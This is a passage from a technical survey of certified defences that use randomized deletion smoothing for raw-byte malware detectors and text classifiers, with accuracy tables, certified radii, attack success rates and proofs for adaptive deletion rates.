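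Executables can lose far more bytes before this happens. A file of a million bytes keeps about 5,000 of them at a 99.5% deletion rate and 1,000 at 99.9%. Huang and colleagues suggest that accuracy can remain high partly because the 1,000 votes together draw on almost the whole file, but at 99.9% they draw on only about 63% of it. Any two particular bytes survive together in one copy out of a million, so a detector can't rely on specific combinations of bytes. It has to use signals that are spread widely or repeated often, such as how frequently each byte value occurs.

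### Training on thinned copies

Cohen and colleagues explain that strongly noised images have almost no overlap with natural ones, so a base classifier trained only on clean images can't be expected to label them correctly. Heavy deletion causes the same problem for sequences, because it breaks up sentences and machine instructions and puts elements side by side that were far apart in the original.

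The remedy is to replace each training sequence with a copy thinned by random deletion, keeping the same label. In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues start from RoBERTa, a language model pre-trained on ordinary text, and continue its training on thinned texts. For malware, Huang and colleagues train MalConv, a small convolutional network that reads raw bytes, and keep at least 500 bytes in every training copy to stabilise training. They drop this minimum when they certify because the proof requires the mechanism to delete each byte independently.

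On Sleipnir2, the ordinary MalConv took 22 hours for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) and converged after 15. With 95% deletion, training took 39 hours for 100 epochs and converged after 50. Each epoch was slightly faster, but the network needed over three times as many to converge. Deletion does not always slow learning down. On VTFeed, a dataset about four times as large, the smoothed version converged after 20 epochs and the ordinary one after 25. Masking takes longer than deletion because masked copies keep their full length. On a desktop computer, one epoch took 354 seconds with 90% deletion and 1,692 seconds with 90% masking.

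### The cost of certifying one input

Each certificate takes 5,000 runs of the base classifier. These runs use only copies of the input with random deletions, because the proof covers the neighbouring sequences. Huang and colleagues stress this advantage in *AdaptDel*, since a naive approach would repeat the estimate for every sequence in the edit-distance ball.

The copies are shorter than the original input, which offsets part of the added computation. At a deletion rate of 90%, the 5,000 copies contain about as many elements as 500 whole inputs, and at 99.5% about as many as 25. Making the copies can take longer than classifying them. When Huang and colleagues timed 1,000 copies of a 1 MB file at 90% deletion, the deletion step took 10.42 seconds on an ordinary processor, and MalConv then needed 0.07 seconds on a graphics card. Deletion is slow because the program has to make a random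 decision about each of a million bytes for every copy. Huang and colleagues did not optimise this step, and note that running it in parallel or on the graphics card might speed it up.

Their totals for whole test sets show how much certification adds:

| Test set | Deletion rate | Ordinary MalConv, no certificate | Smoothed MalConv with certificates | Time per certified file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
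| Sleipnir2 (13,904 files) | 95% | 5 minutes | 65 hours | 17 seconds |
| VTFeed (27,832 files) | 97% | 4 minutes | 500 hours | 65 seconds |

The two rows come from different machines, so they are not directly comparable. On Sleipnir2, certification with 95% masking took 210 hours, more than three times as long as with deletion. Huang and colleagues found that deletion had a similar threefold advantage over masking for text.

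A filter that only classifies inputs, without certifying them, can skip the second batch of copies and often most of the first. The attack experiments in both *RS-Del* and *CERT-ED* used 100 copies per prediction to keep the computation manageable. For photographs, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds to make a prediction from 100 noisy copies and 110 seconds to compute a certificate from 100,000.

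## Certified malware detection on raw bytes

Huang and colleagues first tested random deletion on Windows programs, which are long enough to withstand high deletion rates.

An attacker can disguise a program in many ways without changing what it does, but every disguise can be made by inserting, deleting and substituting bytes. Moving a block of 1,000 bytes, for example, takes at most 1,000 deletions and 1,000 insertions. The certificate therefore covers any disguise that stays within its limit on the number of edits, whatever technique the attacker uses.

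Random deletion suits static detectors, which examine a file without running it. Dynamic detectors observe a program as it runs, and a program missing most of its bytes usually can't run. One could instead delete entries from a recorded list of the program's calls to the operating system, but Huang and colleagues leave this to future work.

### The detector and the two collections of programs

MalConv was one of the first neural networks to classify programs from raw bytes instead of features that experts chose. It turns each byte into eight numbers and scans the file in blocks of 500 bytes with 128 filters. It keeps only each filter's strongest response in the file, and a final layer turns these responses into a malware score.

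Huang and colleagues truncate every file to 2 MB. The certificate still holds. An inserted byte may push another byte past the cut-off, but this combined change lowers the bound on the score no more than a single substitution does.

The malware in Sleipnir2 comes from VirusShare, a public repository, and the benign programs come from a Windows 7 machine on which Huang and colleagues had installed over 300 packages. VTFeed consists of files that passed through VirusTotal during two weeks of 2020. VirusTotal checks uploads with dozens of antivirus products, and a file counts as malicious if at least 40 of 68 products flagged it and as benign if none did. VTFeed leaves out files that 1 to 39 products flagged, so a detector may do worse on a live feed, which includes these disputed files.

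### Accuracy and certified radius

| Collection | Deletion rate | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius (bytes) | Median radius as a share of file size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | none | 98.9% | – | – |
| Sleipnir2 | 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 0.002% |
| Sleipnir2 | 95% | 97.8% | 13 | 0.005% |
| Sleipnir2 | 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 0.009% |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 0.03% |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 0.06% |
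| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 0.23% |
| VTFeed | none | 98.9% | – | – |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 | 0.005% |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 | 0.01% |

The median certified radii are at or near the maximum that the deletion rate allows, so the important question is how much accuracy falls at a higher rate.

On Sleipnir2, accuracy seems to fall only slightly at deletion rates up to 99.5%. At that rate, the detector classifies 91% of the test files correctly with a certified radius of at least 128 bytes, and another 5.5% correctly with smaller radii. To reach 128 bytes, about 98% of a file's randomly deleted copies must be classified the same way.

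Clean accuracy understates how much more malware the detectors miss after smoothing. Huang and colleagues adjusted each detector to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of the benign test files, so nearly all the remaining errors are missed malware. On Sleipnir2, the unsmoothed network missed 1.8% of the malicious files, and the smoothed one missed 6.8% at 99.5% deletion. The accuracy figures for VTFeed imply that the smoothed detector missed about a quarter of the malware at 99% deletion, compared with less than 2% without smoothing. The paper's table shows a 12-point loss of accuracy on VTFeed at 99% deletion. Its discussion puts the loss at no more than 7 percentage points, which is right for 97% deletion.

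The difference between the collections may be due to the sources of their files. Sleipnir2 takes its malware and its benign programs from separate sources, so a detector can exploit incidental differences between the two, including any in byte frequencies that survive heavy deletion. All the files in VTFeed came through the same service. No experiment has tested this explanation, but the results on VTFeed are probably the better guide to how much smoothing would reduce accuracy in practice.

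Accuracy on Sleipnir2 may drop sharply at 99.9% deletion because the base classifier has to judge copies of most files that are shorter than any it saw in training. A typical file in this dataset is about 250 KB, so about 250 bytes remain at that rate, which is half of one MalConv block. Every training copy had at least 500 bytes.

At 99.5% deletion, the radius ranges from 0 to 9% of file size. The radius in bytes hardly depends on file length, so only small files reach the upper end. A radius of 137 bytes is 9% of a 1.5 KB file but 0.014% of a 1 MB file.

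### A larger radius for malicious files

Attackers have little reason to make a benign program look malicious, so Huang and colleagues tested how much lowering the vote threshold for "malicious" enlarges the certified radius for malicious files. The figures below are for Sleipnir2 at 99.5% deletion, with the false alarm rate held at 0.5%.

| Votes needed for "malicious" | Median radius, malicious files (ceiling) | Median radius, benign files | Malware missed |
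|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 (138) | 137 | 6.8% |
| 10% | 455 (459) | 20 | 6.8% |
| 5% | 578 (597) | 10 | 6.6% |
| 1% | 582 (918) | 1 | 7.1% |
| 0.5% | 506 (1,057) | 0 | 6.9% |

Requiring only 5% of the votes would likely cause far more false alarms on its own. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues also raised the malware score that the base classifier needs to vote "malicious" on any one copy. The two changes roughly cancel out for unmodified files, so the share of missed malware barely changes.

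The stricter base classifier also explains why the gains stop. At a threshold of 5%, the median radius of 578 bytes corresponds to a vote share of at least 99.5% for "malicious". At 1%, the share is only about 96%, because more copies of a malicious file fall short of the required score. Below 5%, the ceiling on the radius keeps rising, but the median stays far below it and shrinks at 0.5%. A threshold of 5% is the better choice in this table, since lowering it to 1% adds 4 bytes to the median radius for malicious files and removes nearly all the protection for benign ones.

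### Counting instructions instead of bytes

The proof works for sequences of any elements, including whole machine instructions. Huang and colleagues used Ghidra, a program that translates machine code back into readable instructions, to find where each instruction begins and ends. The smoothing mechanism then deletes complete instructions and treats each byte outside the code as a separate element. Replacing one three-byte instruction with another counts as one edit instead of up to three.

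The results on Sleipnir2 are close to those for bytes. Raising the deletion rate from 99.5% to 99.9% lowers clean accuracy from 96.8% to 86.1% and increases the median radius from 137 to 689 elements. Certification takes about twice as long as with bytes, and the test set takes 140 hours at 95% deletion.

Huang and colleagues consider the instruction-level guarantee arguably stronger because one instruction may contain several bytes. This is true for an attacker who replaces whole instructions, but it need not hold for byte edits. Instructions on ordinary Windows machines vary in length, so inserting one byte can change where Ghidra places the boundaries of the instructions after it, and may then count as several instruction edits. A radius of 137 instructions therefore does not imply a radius of 137 bytes.

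### Deletion compared with masking

As a baseline, Huang and colleagues trained MalConv with randomized ablation, which masks bytes and certifies robustness only to byte substitutions. When both methods removed the same share of bytes, by deletion or masking, randomized deletion had higher certified accuracy at every radius on Sleipnir2.

On files this long, the two methods give almost the same radius for the same votes, so most of the difference must come from the base classifiers. MalConv was hard to train on masked files because the mask symbol filled most of each input and distorted the training updates. Huang and colleagues limited the size of these updates, but training still converged more slowly and ended with a higher loss. A network designed for masked bytes might reduce the difference.

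### How 128 bytes compares with real attacks

Huang and colleagues argue that 128 bytes is a useful radius based on tests with YARA, a tool that security analysts use to match files against hand-written rules. They ran a rule set from the company Nextron Systems on a sample of VTFeed programs and found that in 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule. They infer that an attacker could evade most of the rules with fewer than 128 edits. This result shows how little of a file many rules depend on, but it doesn't show how many edits it takes to fool a neural network.

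Published attacks on neural detectors are better evidence on that point, and most make far more edits. Huang and colleagues ran five attacks on 500 malicious files from Sleipnir2. HField edited a median of 17 bytes and HDOS 58 bytes, but Disp edited 17.2 KB, Slack 34.7 KB and GAMMA 2.10 MB. At 99.5% deletion, the median certificate covers the typical HField and HDOS attack but is far too small to cover the others.

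The paper also reports how often each attack succeeded against MalConv with and without smoothing. White-box attackers can inspect the model's internals, while black-box attackers see only its scores. The paper counts six attacks because Disp appears in both settings. The VTFeed tests used 100 files. Each attack had five attempts per file and was counted as successful on that file if any attempt worked.

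| Attack | Sleipnir2, ordinary MalConv | Sleipnir2, smoothed | VTFeed, ordinary MalConv | VTFeed, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HField (black-box) | 0.6% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| HDOS (black-box) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Disp (black-box) | 0.8% | 0% | 10.9% | 0% |
| Disp (white-box) | 73.8% | 56.7% | 94.1% | 74.5% |
| Slack (white-box) | 57.9% | 85.3% | 96.0% | 43.9% |
| GAMMA (black-box) | 99.2% | 54.1% | 76.2% | 100% |

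HField and HDOS, the two attacks small enough for a certificate, almost never fooled the undefended detector. The certificate therefore adds little practical protection in these tests, though it rules out a better attack of the same size. Huang and colleagues write that both attacks tend to fall within their certificates, but they ran the attack tests at a deletion rate of 97%, where no certified radius can exceed 22 bytes. A 22-byte radius covers the typical HField attack but not the typical HDOS attack, which could only be covered at a deletion rate of about 98.8%.

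Smoothing offers no guarantee against the larger attacks, and its measured benefit is uneven. It reduced the success of white-box Disp by about 20 percentage points on both collections. It made Slack more successful on Sleipnir2 and less successful on VTFeed, and had the opposite effect on GAMMA.

Huang and colleagues also altered files to evade the ordinary MalConv and then submitted them to the smoothed one. White-box Disp and Slack now succeeded on less than 3% of files, so these attacks work much less well for an attacker who cannot probe the smoothed detector. GAMMA, however, succeeded on 99.6% of the Sleipnir2 files, compared with 54.1% when it targeted the smoothed detector directly. The direct attack had evidently missed many alterations that would have worked, so 54.1% is a serious underestimate of the detector's weakness.

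### Certificates for contiguous changes

Another family of certificates covers much larger changes, provided they are confined to one part of the file. *DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies de-randomized smoothing, an idea from image classification, to MalConv. The detector divides a file into non-overlapping windows, classifies each one separately and takes a majority vote. If an attacker overwrites one contiguous run of bytes, only the votes from windows that overlap it can change. A file has few enough windows that the detector can classify all of them, so the certificate is deterministic.

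Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, use the same kind of vote and extend the certificate to some insertions. Suppose each window, which they call a chunk, has z bytes. An overwritten run of p bytes touches at most

Δ = ceil(p/z) + 1

chunks. Each vote that switches from "malicious" to "benign" reduces the lead of "malicious" by two, and a tie counts as malicious. The verdict "malicious" is therefore safe if it leads by at least 2Δ votes.

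If a 256,000-byte file is split into 500 chunks of 512 bytes, and 450 chunks vote "malicious" and 50 vote "benign", the lead is 400, so Δ can be as high as 200. The verdict then stays the same under any contiguous overwrite of up to 101,888 bytes, about 40% of the file. It also stays the same if 200 bytes are overwritten anywhere in the file, since they touch at most 200 chunks. So against substitutions alone, chunk voting can certify a larger radius for such a file than random deletion does at 99.5%.

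Insertions are the weak point. One extra byte near the start of a file shifts the contents of every later chunk, and all their votes may change. To limit the damage, Gibert and colleagues pad the header and each section of the program with zeros to a multiple of the chunk size before splitting the file. If the attacker then adds a separate section, the old chunks keep their contents and the new ones only add votes. A lead of Δ is enough in this case. (The padding is necessary even for bytes added at the end. Without it, 512 bytes added to a 513-byte file can turn a vote of 2 to 0 for "malicious" into 1 to 2, although the stated condition certifies the file.)

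A byte inserted into a section still shifts the rest of that section. If one section makes up most of a program, this single edit can affect most of the votes, so chunk voting may not certify even a Levenshtein radius of 1.

The guarantee extends to large changes of the kinds it covers. Gibert and colleagues tested MalConv with 512-byte chunks on programs of up to 1 MB from BODMAS, a collection from 2019 and 2020. Clean accuracy was 96.1%, versus 97.0% for the ordinary network. Certified accuracy was 93.5% against an overwrite of 10% of the file and 62.5% against an overwrite of 40%. For insertions, it was 85.6% when the added content was half the size of the file and zero when it was as large as the file.

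Whether these guarantees are more useful than an edit distance guarantee depends on what attackers do. Gibert and colleagues argue that attackers usually add content in specific places, because indiscriminate changes break a program, and that a radius of 128 bytes is too small for attacks that add thousands of bytes. Huang and colleagues object that evasion research does not generally assume a single contiguous change, and that many published attacks are not limited to one. Neither kind of guarantee covers an attack like GAMMA in the tests on Sleipnir2, where the median change of 2.10 MB is several times the size of a typical file.

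Gibert and colleagues also compared the two defences. On 500 malicious files altered by several attacks at once, MalConv with chunk voting detected 85.2%, and MalConv with random deletion detected 66.0%. However, they report a deletion rate of 3% and attribute it to the original paper, which used 97% in its attack tests. At 3%, the largest possible certified radius is zero, so the comparison is weak evidence about random deletion at rates high enough to certify a nonzero radius.

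Two more recent projects pursue guarantees other than byte-level edit distance. In a Princeton thesis, Lee (2025) extends DRSM with techniques used to protect image classifiers against localized changes. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) consider raw bytes too computationally demanding to process and describe each program by 2,381 features, such as byte counts, header fields and imported libraries. They randomly remove groups of features, add noise to some of the others and take a vote over 50 copies. The resulting radius covers changes to the features. One inserted byte can change many features, so the radius does not correspond to any fixed number of byte edits.

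## Certified text classification under word and token edits

News items and emails are far shorter than programs, so deletion leaves much less text to classify. In *CERT-ED* (2024), Huang and colleagues tested how large a certified radius such short inputs allow and derived the certificate for more than two classes.

### Words as elements

Huang and colleagues split each text at its spaces, so the mechanism deletes whole words and the certificate counts edits to them. They chose words because most earlier attacks and defences also work on words. RoBERTa later breaks the remaining words into smaller pieces, but this happens inside the base classifier, so it does not affect the guarantee.

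When the elements are words, a typo can count as one edit or two. In "claim your free prize now", changing "free" to either "fr3e" or "FR33!" is one edit, because one word replaces another. Removing a space to get "freeprize" is two edits, a substitution and a deletion. Adding a space to get "pr ize" is also two, a substitution and an insertion.

A radius of 3 words therefore covers three completely rewritten words but not two misplaced spaces. A single character edit amounts to at most two word edits, so a radius of R words guarantees robustness to R/2 character edits, rounded down. A defender who cares mainly about typos could use characters as elements instead. Huang and colleagues note that their method allows this, but they tested only words.

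### More than two classes

*RS-Del* already covers any number of classes in theory, although its experiments have only two. Huang and colleagues left the runner-up's score out of the *RS-Del* certificate because estimating it makes certification by sampling less efficient, but *CERT-ED* includes it.

The derivation needs a limit on how far a rival can rise under any mixture of edits. If the adversary makes s substitutions, a insertions and d deletions, the deletion proof shows that a rival with score μ₂ can reach at most

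p_del^(a−d) · μ₂ + 1 − p_del^(s+a)

Subtracting this from the lower bound for the predicted class gives the smallest lead that class can have:

lead ≥ 2 · p_del^(s+a) − 1 − (1 − μ + μ₂) · p_del^(a−d)

For r substitutions and no other edits, this becomes μ − μ₂ − 2(1 − p_del^r). Setting it to zero and solving for r gives the radius formula with (2 + μ₂ − μ)/2 in the logarithm.

Substitutions are again the worst case. The proof in *CERT-ED* shows only that the lead shrinks with each additional substitution, and does not compare substitutions with insertions or deletions. The formula above provides that comparison, because replacing a substitution with an insertion or a deletion raises the bound on the lead, as long as that bound was above −1.

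The new formula's gain over *RS-Del* depends on how the defender estimates the runner-up's share of the vote. Suppose the sports article now gets 2,800 of 4,000 sampled votes for "sports" and 400 for the runner-up. If the defender uses the simpler bound, which treats every vote not cast for "sports" as a vote for the runner-up, the radius is 1, the same as with *RS-Del*. If the defender computes a separate confidence bound for each of the two classes, using half of the permitted error rate for each, the radius is 3.

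*RS-Del* also lets a defender favour one class by subtracting a smaller threshold from its score than from the others, but its formula for more than two classes is then stricter than necessary. If the threshold for "fraud" is 0.1 below the rest, ν for "fraud" is 0.45 with two classes but 0.9 with three. A value of 0.45 is enough in both cases, because no rival can get more than the remaining votes. Defenders can therefore use the two-class formula for any number of classes.

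### Accuracy and radius on five datasets

Huang and colleagues used five English datasets. AG-News and IMDB are standard benchmarks, but few attackers have a reason to target them. The other three are more realistic targets. Spam-assassin contains emails, and LUN and SatNews test the detection of unreliable news. The base classifier was RoBERTa, trained separately for each dataset and deletion rate.

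Each cell below gives the clean accuracy followed by the median certified radius in words. The last row shows the largest radius possible at each deletion rate.

| Dataset | Average words | No smoothing | 80% deletion | 90% deletion | 95% deletion | 99% deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 38 | 94.8% | 93.3%, 2 | 91.7%, 3 | 87.8%, 3 | 25.1%, 0 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.5% | 89.6%, 1 | 88.3%, 2 | 85.6%, 3 | 68.0%, 6 |
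| Spam-assassin | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8%, 3 | 97.8%, 6 | 97.8%, 10 | 84.2%, 25 |
| LUN | 270 | 99.2% | 98.9%, 3 | 98.3%, 6 | 96.1%, 10 | 86.9%, 19 |
| SatNews | 385 | 94.2% | 95.6%, 2 | 93.2%, 5 | 92.1%, 8 | 85.8%, 16 |
| Ceiling | – | – | 3 | 6 | 13 | 68 |

The median radius stays at or near the ceiling at every deletion rate on malware, but on text it falls well short once the rate reaches 95%, because the votes are too divided. A SatNews article keeps about four words at 99% deletion, and RoBERTa often classifies different sets of four words differently. However, the text certificates are much larger relative to the length of the input. Ten words are about 4% of an average email in Spam-assassin, while the median malware certificate at 99.5% deletion covers 0.06% of the file.

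The task affects robustness and accuracy as much as text length does. IMDB reviews are about as long as the emails, yet their median radius at 90% deletion is 2, compared with 6 for the emails, and smoothing lowers accuracy by five points rather than a fraction of a point. Huang and colleagues suggest that sentiment often depends on single words such as "not", which deletion usually removes.

At 99% deletion, about two thirds of the copies of an average AG-News item are empty, and accuracy is no better than guessing among the four topics. The median radius is 0 even though two thirds of the votes are enough to certify around 20 words, probably because misclassified texts count as having radius zero. If so, each median is the largest radius at which about half of the test texts are both correctly classified and certified.

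A single rate for all texts is also a poor fit when their lengths vary, and *AdaptDel* later made the rate depend on length.

On an A100 graphics card, certifying one text at 90% deletion took between 2.4 seconds on AG-News and 5.8 seconds on SatNews. Each training epoch was faster than for an ordinary RoBERTa because the inputs were shorter. On AG-News, an epoch took 231 seconds instead of 517, though the smoothed model trained for 100 epochs instead of 65.

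### Masking words instead of deleting them

The baseline in these experiments was RanMASK, which *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adapted from randomized ablation. Language models such as RoBERTa are pretrained to fill in masked words, so masked text resembles their training data more than masked bytes resemble MalConv's. *RobustMask* (2025) applies the same idea to models that rank documents.

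Zeng and colleagues say their method also defends against character-level changes. This is true for misspellings such as "fo0tba1l", but the certificate does not cover typos that add or remove a space, because they change the number of words.

At a rate of 90%, deletion was 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points more accurate than masking on the four datasets with longer texts, and its median radius was the same or one word larger. Masking did better on AG-News, with an accuracy of 92.4% and a median radius of 4 words, compared with 91.7% and 3 words for deletion. Masking preserves the text's length and the positions of the remaining words, which Huang and colleagues think is useful when few words are left. On long texts, however, the many mask symbols may make classification harder. At 95% masking, accuracy on IMDB fell to 50%.

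Some published radii for masking also rest on an approximation. Zeng and colleagues prove that d substitutions can lower the predicted class's score by at most β · Δ. Δ is the probability that at least one altered word stays visible, and β is the probability that the base classifier outputs the predicted class on masked copies of the original text that show at least one of those positions. The bound always holds with β set to 1. A smaller β gives a larger radius, but its true value depends on which words the attacker picks, which the defender does not know. *MaskPure* (2024), which follows their procedure, approximates β by the overall score μ.

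This replacement can certify too many substitutions. For a long text with 90% masking and μ = 0.9, replacing five words gives a Δ of about 0.41. With β = 0.9, the score appears to stay above 0.53. But if the base classifier was right on every copy that showed any of those five words, β is 1 and the score can fall to 0.49, so only four substitutions are provably safe. Zeng and colleagues report that more than half of AG-News texts are certified against five substitutions, whereas Huang and colleagues measured a median of 4 at 90% masking. The approximation may account for part of the difference.

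### Counting the texts inside the ball

A radius of 4 substitutions and a radius of 3 edits are hard to compare because each ball contains texts that the other lacks. Huang and colleagues therefore count the texts in each ball, a number they call the certified cardinality. They assume RoBERTa's vocabulary size of 50,265 words. The count for substitutions is exact, but for edits they use a lower bound, which is the count for a text of the same length that repeats a single word. Such a text has the fewest neighbours. The exact count for edits would be about ten times as large.

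Two substitutions in a 38-word news item can produce about 1.8 trillion texts, and two edits of any kind can produce at least 5.6 trillion. A third substitution multiplies the first number by about 600,000. The number of texts therefore depends far more on the radius than on whether the certificate covers insertions and deletions.

Counting certified texts makes small differences in radius look enormous. On SatNews at a rate of 95%, the median radius is 8 words for deletion and 7 for masking. The median counts differ by a factor of almost 50 million, mostly because of the one extra word. Also on SatNews, Huang and colleagues find that deletion certifies up to 10^10 times as many texts as masking at the same certified accuracy, which is equivalent to one or two words of radius on texts of this length.

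Nearly all the texts in these counts are also meaningless. The ball around "claim your free prize now" includes "claim your gearbox prize now" and about 50,000 others that differ only in the third word. Zeng and colleagues note that attack programs list up to 50 synonyms for a word. Even if every word had 50 usable replacements, only about one in 10^24 of the texts with eight substituted words would use only those replacements. A certificate can therefore cover more texts without ruling out any more attacks that a reader would find convincing.

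The assumed vocabulary is another weakness. RoBERTa's 50,265 entries include word fragments, while the certificate treats any string between two spaces as a word, including any misspelling. The ball therefore contains infinitely many texts unless word length is capped. Doubling the assumed vocabulary would multiply the count at radius 8 by about 256 without changing the guarantee.

When deletion's radius is at least as large as masking's, its ball contains every text that masking certifies, plus others that involve insertions and deletions, so comparing the two methods does not require counting the certified texts. This is the case for a typical text on the four datasets with longer texts at a rate of 90%. The count matters only for cases like AG-News, where masking certifies more texts (10^22.9 compared with 10^18.7) even though its certificate does not cover even one inserted word.

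### Accuracy under attack

Huang and colleagues also ran five published attacks on 1,000 test texts from each dataset, with the deletion and masking rates both set to 90%. BERT-Attack and TextFooler replace words, DeepWordBug changes characters within words, and Clare and BAE-I can make edits other than substitutions. The table shows how many texts each model still classified correctly under DeepWordBug and Clare.

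| Dataset | DeepWordBug, no smoothing | DeepWordBug, masking | DeepWordBug, deletion | Clare, no smoothing | Clare, masking | Clare, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 43.5% | 47.7% | 56.9% | 29.5% | 77.3% | 67.9% |
| IMDB | 30.0% | 45.9% | 49.9% | 50.3% | 85.5% | 82.3% |
| Spam-assassin | 80.2% | 92.1% | 94.3% | 92.1% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| LUN | 78.5% | 90.5% | 93.3% | 91.5% | 93.8% | 95.3% |
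| SatNews | 61.4% | 80.8% | 81.8% | 84.5% | 91.2% | 93.2% |

Deletion beat masking against all three substitution and character attacks on every dataset. Masking did better against Clare and BAE-I on AG-News, IMDB and Spam-assassin, even though its certificate does not cover insertions. Deletion did better in 19 of the 25 comparisons in the paper's table (20 according to its text).

The figures for Clare partly reflect the speed of the models, because each attack had ten minutes per text and counted as failed if it ran out of time. On SatNews, every Clare attack on the two smoothed models timed out, so the 93.2% for deletion is its clean accuracy on the sample. Huang and colleagues also attribute masking's advantage on AG-News to speed. Clare made an average of 8,891 queries to the deletion model but only 4,253 to the slower masking model, so deletion faced a stronger attack. An attacker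 with more time would probably do better against both. The time limit affects DeepWordBug less, since on IMDB it needed about one minute per text against deletion and two and a half against masking.

Smoothing helped more against attackers who could not query the smoothed model. Huang and colleagues gave the deletion model altered texts that had fooled the ordinary RoBERTa, and it classified 75% to 97% of them correctly, depending on the dataset and the attack.

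### Guarantees in embedding space

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023), the other certified method for word insertions and deletions, represents each word as a vector of numbers, called an embedding, and pads or cuts every text to a fixed number of slots. It describes an edit as a combination of two changes, in which some vectors take new values and some move to other slots. The certificates for insertions and deletions each set separate limits on the changes in value and the total movement.

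The limit on certified movement is the main obstacle to an edit-distance guarantee. Suppose "claim your free prize now" fills a window of five slots and the attacker deletes "claim". The other four words each move one slot, and the blank moves from the first slot to the last, for a total movement of 8. The certified movement is at most 5, the number of slots, even if the classifier is completely confident. In a full window of n slots, deleting the first word causes a movement of 2(n − 1), which exceeds n for n > 2.

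The radius of zero that Huang and colleagues assign to Text-CRS follows from this calculation, but strictly applies only to texts that fill the window. In a window of ten slots, the same deletion causes a movement of 8, and a sufficiently confident classifier could be certified against a movement of that size.

A second limit applies to insertions. When the window is full, an inserted word pushes out the last one, and the vectors of these two words can be as far apart as those of any two words. According to the values Zhang and colleagues report, the certified distance is smaller than this maximum, so the certificate does not cover every possible inserted word. Their average certified accuracy of 81.7% refers to these separate limits, so it is not comparable with certified accuracy at a radius measured in words.

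For deletions, the weakness may lie in the theorem rather than the smoothing. The mechanism shuffles all the slots uniformly at random before passing them to the base classifier, so the smoothed classifier's scores, and therefore its prediction, are the same for every word order. A proof that used this fact would not need the movement limit. The drawback of such a guarantee is that the base classifier cannot use word order.

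## Deletion rates that grow with the length of the input

Yelp reviews can range from one sentence to more than 800 words. At a deletion rate of 90%, a 30-word review keeps about three words, often too few to tell what the customer thought. A 900-word review keeps about 90, probably more than a classifier needs, but the certified radius can't exceed 6 words for either review. A higher rate would raise that limit for the long review but make the short one unreadable.

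In *AdaptDel* (NeurIPS 2025), Huang and colleagues let the deletion rate depend on the input. In their slides, they suggest a rate of 60% for the headline "Money Funds Fell in Latest Week" and 90% for a news item about four times as long. At 60%, the headline keeps two or three of its six words, and the largest possible radius is 1.

### Why the rate cannot simply follow the input

The fixed-rate proof compares the random copies of an input x with those of an altered input x′, and assumes that the mechanism deletes elements from both at the same rate. If the rate depends on length, an edit that inserts or deletes an element changes the rate, and the fixed-rate formula may certify too large a radius.

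Suppose a defender deletes 90% of the words in texts of up to 200 words and 99% in longer ones. The base classifier labels a copy "spam" if it has at least ten words left and "not spam" otherwise. For a 200-word text, more than 99% of the copies have at least ten words, so the fixed-rate formula gives a radius of 6. If an attacker inserts one word, the deletion rate rises to 99%. The copies then average about two words, and fewer than one in 10,000 has ten or more, so this single edit changes the prediction to "not spam".

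Gaussian noise on images has the same problem. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) warns that choosing noise separately for each input may invalidate the certificate, because the guarantee assumes the same noise distribution for the original and perturbed images. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) avoids this with two smoothed models. The first sets the noise level, which is certified to stay constant within some radius. The second classifies the image, and the final radius is the smaller of the two models' radii. AdaptDel instead lets the deletion rate change within the certified radius, and its bound accounts for that change.

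### Matched copies with different rates

The proof again pairs the deletion patterns of x and x′ that keep the same shared elements. Write ψ for the deletion rate at x and ψ′ for the rate at x′. If a pair of patterns keeps i elements, the pattern for x′ is

(ψ′^|x′| / ψ^|x|) · ρ^i, with ρ = ψ(1 − ψ′) / (ψ′(1 − ψ)),

times as probable as its partner for x. With a fixed rate, ρ is 1 and the ratio is the same for every pair. With a variable rate, it depends on how many elements survive.

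Suppose a 200-word text has a deletion rate of 0.90, and inserting one word raises the rate to 0.9005. The probability of drawing a given copy of the original text is then multiplied by about 0.95 if the copy keeps 10 words, 0.90 if it keeps 20, and 0.85 if it keeps 30. The higher rate makes long copies rarer, so votes on them lose more weight than votes on short copies.

The bound must therefore allow for the worst way to distribute the votes. Huang and colleagues treat this as a knapsack problem, in which one selects items under a constraint on their total weight. Each paired pattern is an item. Its weight is its probability at x, and its value is its probability at x′. As in the fixed-rate proof, the paired patterns must contribute at least

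W = μ − 1 + ψ^(|x|−L)

to the score at x, where L is the length of the longest common subsequence. The worst base classifier reaches this weight with the smallest possible total value.

A greedy algorithm solves this problem. All patterns that keep the same number of elements have the same weight and value, so there are only L + 1 kinds of item. The worst classifier assigns the predicted class to copies until their total weight reaches W, starting with those that lose the most probability. These are the longest copies if the edit raised the deletion rate, and the shortest if it lowered the rate.

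A pattern can't be split, so the last group may not fit exactly. Huang and colleagues take only as many whole patterns from it as fit below W. The selection then falls slightly short of the required weight, and its value can only be at or below the true minimum, which keeps the certificate sound. They estimate that this rounding typically costs less than 10^−7 when the rate is fixed, in which case the rest of the bound equals the one in *RS-Del*. (The printed formula also omits a factor of ψ^(|x|−L) from the weights. When the rates differ, this makes the bound a little lower than necessary, so it is still valid.)

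In the example with one inserted word, suppose μ = 0.95. In the worst case, the 5% of copies that get no vote are the shortest ones, those with up to 12 words and some with 13. At the new rate, these make up 5.2% of the paired copies. The inserted word is deleted with probability 0.9005, so the score is at least 0.9005 × 0.948 ≈ 0.853. With a fixed rate of 0.90, the bound is 0.855. A substitution doesn't change the length or the rate, so its bound is 0.85 whether the rate is fixed or grows with length.

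The same argument gives an upper limit on the votes for a rival class. In the worst case, those votes come from the copies that gain the most probability and from every unpaired copy of x′.

### Counting edits instead of listing texts

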